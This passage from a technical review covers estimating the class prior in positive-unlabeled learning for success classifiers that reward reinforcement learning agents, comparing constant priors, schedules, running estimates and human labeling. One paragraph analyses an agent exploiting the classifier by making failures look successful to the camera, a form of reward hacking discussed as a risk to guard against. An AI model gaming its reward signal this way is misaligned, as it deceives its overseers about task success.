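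The method in the last row doesn't need this help. It alternates between estimating the prior and training for one pass through the data. During training, a filter like AGILE's discards a share of the negatives equal to the estimate. The first 100 passes use naive training instead, because early estimates are often close to 1 and the filter would discard nearly every negative. On the two groups of CIFAR-10 photos, the resulting classifier was 82.7% accurate, compared with 77.2% for one trained with the non-negative PU risk and the true prior. So not knowing the prior need not reduce accuracy when the data stay fixed. With a simpler network on the same photos, however, the error in the estimated prior was 0.225, worse than the plain best bin's 0.177.

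Best-bin estimation is still in use, for example in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026). But many researchers continue to treat the prior as given. For example, *Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-unlabeled Data* (2026) assumes the prior is known and leaves estimation to separate methods.

Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, avoided estimating the share of successes for each dataset. They pretrained a small network on synthetic datasets with many different shares of positives. Given a new set of positive and unlabeled examples, the network returns a probability for each unlabeled one without further training. On 20 datasets, it had higher average accuracy than four standard PU methods. This approach would suit a changing buffer because it needs no retraining, but the network works on tables of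 numbers, not camera images.

### Tuning without labeled failures

Choosing a learning rate or a stopping point also requires a measure of the classifier's quality. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) benchmark 17 PU methods in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*. They note that many earlier papers measured quality with labeled negatives, which aren't available in a real PU problem, and they test two substitutes.

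*Proxy accuracy* is 2η′ times the share of held-out positives that the classifier accepts, plus the share of unlabeled examples that it rejects. Ranking classifiers by proxy accuracy matches ranking them by true accuracy if the prior η′ is correct, but a wrong prior can put a worse classifier first. In the mug example, with the correct prior of 0.4, a classifier that accepts only "on" scores 2 × 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.61 = 1.33, and one that rejects everything scores 1. If the team assumes a prior of 0.2, the first classifier's score falls to 0.97, and the team would pick the one that rejects everything.

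*Proxy AUC* is the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random unlabeled example. It doesn't require a prior, but it measures only the order of the scores, not whether they fall on the correct side of 0.5. On one CIFAR-10 task, the non-negative PU method was 82.0% accurate when Wang and colleagues tuned it by proxy accuracy, 75.6% by proxy AUC and 82.4% by true labels. Proxy AUC would be safer for choosing a classifier when the reward depends mainly on ranking than when it depends on a threshold.

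No method was best on every dataset and measure, and some of the early, simple ones did well. Wang and colleagues also found a mistake in how researchers compare methods. Moving labeled positives out of the unlabeled pool lowers the pool's prior. In the example with 1,000 states, removing the 100 labeled successes leaves 300 among 900, so η drops from 0.40 to 0.33. Methods designed for separate samples then use the wrong value. Adding the positives back to each unlabeled batch raised the non-negative method's accuracy on the same task from 82.0% to 85.5%. A team that removes confirmed successes from its replay buffer would make the same mistake.

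### Which states does the prior describe?

η has to describe the states on which the classifier trains, which may differ greatly from what the current policy does. Suppose that the share of successes among new states rises steadily from 0 to 0.8 during training and that the buffer keeps everything. The last column shows how an ideal classifier would score an unmistakable success if it trained only on the newest tenth of the buffer with a constant η′ of 0.4.

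| Training completed | Share among new states | Share in whole buffer | Share in newest tenth | Score with η′ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.53 |

If the team measures the current policy and uses that share for the whole buffer, its prior is twice the true value throughout.

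Sampling rules also change the share of successes. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) describes a system that stores successful episodes in a second buffer and draws 20% of each policy-training batch from it. Early in training, only 2% to 5% of attempts succeed, but about 22% to 24% of the states in a batch come from successful episodes. That system has a true success signal, so it doesn't need to estimate η. A success classifier trained on such batches would need a prior several times higher than the agent's success rate.

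Episode length also limits η. If a 50-step episode can succeed only at its last step, η never exceeds 0.02, so a prior of 0.5 is 25 times too high even for a perfect agent.

### When the positives are whole demonstrations

The early frames of a demonstration look much like those of a failed attempt. The mixture equation can still hold if η is defined as the share of visited states that come from successful episodes. But the estimate of η then depends on the few frames that failed attempts never produce.

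Suppose that 50% of demonstration frames show the arm reaching, 40% show it pushing the mug, and 10% show the mug on the coaster. In failed attempts, 50% of frames show reaching, 30% show pushing, and 20% show something else. All episodes have the same length, and the agent succeeds in half of them. The ratio u(s)/p(s) is then 1 for reaching, 0.875 for pushing, and 0.5 for the mug on the coaster. Only the coaster ratio gives the correct prior, and only 10% of demonstration frames show that state. If the classifier can't tell those frames from the ones that show pushing, the best-bin estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

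Teams that have whole demonstrations could estimate the prior by comparing only the final frames of the demonstrations with the final frames of the agent's episodes. This gives the agent's success rate, which has to be weighted by episode length if successful and failed episodes differ in length.

### Methods for a shifting prior

Statisticians have studied classification when the prior changes between training and use. *Positive-Unlabeled Classification under Class Prior Shift and Asymmetric Error* (2018) proves that such a shift is equivalent to changing the relative weight of false positives and false negatives. In *Positive-Unlabeled Classification under Class-Prior Shift*, Nakajima and Sugiyama (2021) train a classifier without the prior by estimating a ratio of densities, and need the priors only when they apply the classifier.

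This would allow training on old and new states from a replay buffer together, then adjusting the scores for the current policy. In the mug example, "near" has a 13% chance of being a success when η is 0.4. If η is 0.76 among the newest states and nothing else has changed, that chance is 41%.

*Prior Shift Estimation for Positive Unlabeled Data* (Mielniczuk, Rejchel and Teisseyre, 2025) estimates the new prior by comparing kernel averages of the positives, an older unlabeled sample and a new one. If only the share of successes changes, the mixture equation implies that the three averages lie on a straight line and that each unlabeled sample's distance from the positives is proportional to its share of failures. If the new sample is half as far from the positives as the older one, its share of failures is also half as large. A random policy provides a starting point, because nearly all the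 states it visits are failures.

However, all of these methods assume that the failures keep the same distribution, while an agent usually starts to fail in new ways as it learns. For example, the earlier random policy left the mug "far" in 98 of 100 states and "near" in two. At η = 0.4, the distance from the visited states to the success examples, measured directly on the shares of "on", "near" and "far", is 47% of the distance for the random policy. This suggests that 53% of the visited states are successes, but the true figure is 40%. The estimate is too high because it counts the change from distant failures to near misses as additional success.

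### A constant or a schedule

No one appears to have published a test of a scheduled or estimated prior for a success classifier inside a reinforcement learning loop. Xu and Denil suggested both a schedule and a running estimate in their 2019 preprint, but left them to future work. *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (2024) retrains a PU classifier on data from a changing policy, and reuses old data to keep the classifier accurate on earlier violations. But that classifier detects whether behavior is allowed, not whether the task has succeeded.

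A constant is the simplest choice, and it isn't affected by the classifier's errors. It tends to be too high early in training, which gives failures high scores, and may be too low later. A constant of 0.5 or more is always at least half of η, so ideal scores for unmistakable successes never fall below 0.5. This may be one reason 0.5 and 0.7 worked well in the experiments described earlier. The choice may matter less with fixed data. *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* reports that its results were not sensitive to the assumed prior. That method uses the PU loss only to find likely negatives, then trains a second classifier on them in the ordinary way.

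The closest test of a schedule comes from image generation, where a generator also improves against a classifier that keeps retraining. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *On Positive-Unlabeled Classification in GAN*, treat generated images as an unlabeled mixture of good and bad ones. They compared four priors on 9,304 cat photographs:

| Prior | Result |
|---|---|
| Smooth rise from 0.1 to 0.7 | Better than the fast rise, and fairly stable later on |
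| Fast rise from 0.3 to 0.7, in steps of 0.1 | Worst on average |
| Constant 0.3 | Stable and competitive |
| Constant 0.5 | Worst at first, best at the end, with large swings |

All four did better than RaGAN, a competing method without the PU correction. But neither schedule clearly beat the constants, and Guo and colleagues used a single random seed. Nobody can measure the true share of "good" images, so we can't tell from this experiment whether any of the priors was close to correct.

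Using a schedule with an agent adds a risk, because the schedule assumes the agent will improve on time. If the agent is stuck at η = 0.1 when the schedule reaches 0.5, the classifier is pushed to label failures as successes, most likely near misses. Rewarding near misses encourages the agent to stay stuck while the schedule keeps rising.

### A running estimate

A running estimate can track the agent's progress, but its errors feed back into the reward. Setting η′ to the classifier's average score on the visited states fails because that average largely reflects the assumed prior, as in Xu and Denil's lifting experiment. This rule can correct an overestimate but not an underestimate. In the mug example, if η′ starts at 0.2, it never changes. If it starts at 0.5 and the classifier's scores are capped at 1, it falls to 0.44, then 0.434, and settles at the upper bound of 0.433.

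Best-bin estimation on held-out data doesn't have this defect, but it can overestimate the share of successes when the agent exploits the classifier. Suppose the agent finds a way to make half of its failures look "on" to the camera while η is still 0.4. The share of visited states that look "on" rises to 0.66, and the estimate of η becomes 0.66/0.9 = 0.73. The higher prior raises the score for "on", which further increases the reward for the trick. Retraining normally lowers the score of a false positive as the agent exploits it, but here the rising estimate cancels that effect.

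An agent that always succeeds in the same way causes the opposite error. In the earlier example, the handle pointed right in half the photographs, but the agent always left it pointing left. At η = 0.9, "on, handle right" makes up 45% of the success examples but only 0.25% of the visited states. The estimated prior is therefore about 0.006, and a classifier that used it would score nearly all of the agent's successes close to 0. The usual upper bound no longer holds because the success examples aren't representative.

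Averaging estimates over time and restricting how far η′ can move between updates would reduce sampling noise, but they wouldn't remove either of these errors, because both persist as long as the agent behaves the same way.

### Labeling a small random sample

A person can label randomly chosen visited states as successes or failures, and the fraction of successes estimates η directly. This doesn't require irreducibility or representative success examples, and the classifier's mistakes can't affect the estimate. However, the person needs a better view than the crude camera provides.

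With 100 labels and η = 0.4, the estimate falls within about 0.10 of the true value 95% of the time. Because overestimates do more harm than moderate underestimates, a team could use the lower end of this range as the prior. If the estimate is 0.40, the prior would be 0.30, and the classifier would still score "on" at 0.69 and "near" at 0.10.

The sample used to estimate η, the share of successes, has to be random. Singh and colleagues ask about the highest-scoring state, which helps correct the classifier, but estimating η from the answers would greatly overstate it. Random sampling is inefficient when successes are rare. If η is 0.02, a random sample of 100 states has about a 13% chance of containing no successes. If each successful episode contains a known number of success states, it is better to label how episodes end. For example, if 60% of 50-step episodes succeed, and only at their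 last step, η is 0.6 / 50 = 0.012.

The main risk is delay, because if η doubles between samples, even the clearest success falls to a score of 0.5. Going from 0.05 to 0.8 takes four doublings, so a run might need five samples, or about 500 labels, compared with the 25 to 75 questions in Singh and colleagues' robot tasks. Old labels remain useful, though, because a stored state doesn't change. If a person labels 40 states from each tenth of training, all 400 labels can be used to estimate the share of successes in the whole buffer, and the latest 40 give a rough figure for its newest tenth.

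Estimating the share of successes is harder if the person can only confirm successes and never reports a failure. For this case, Mansouri and colleagues add a search to their query algorithm that repeatedly narrows the possible range of the prior, using the upper limit of the range in place of the known η. If too few answers confirm a success, the prior must be in the lower half of the range, so the upper limit moves down to the midpoint. If the agent improves during the search, its share of successes could rise above the upper limit.

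When the person reports failures, those labels can also improve the classifier. Xu and Denil give a version of the PU risk that uses known failures as well as success examples and unlabeled states, but they don't test it. This version still uses η, which would come from the same random sample.
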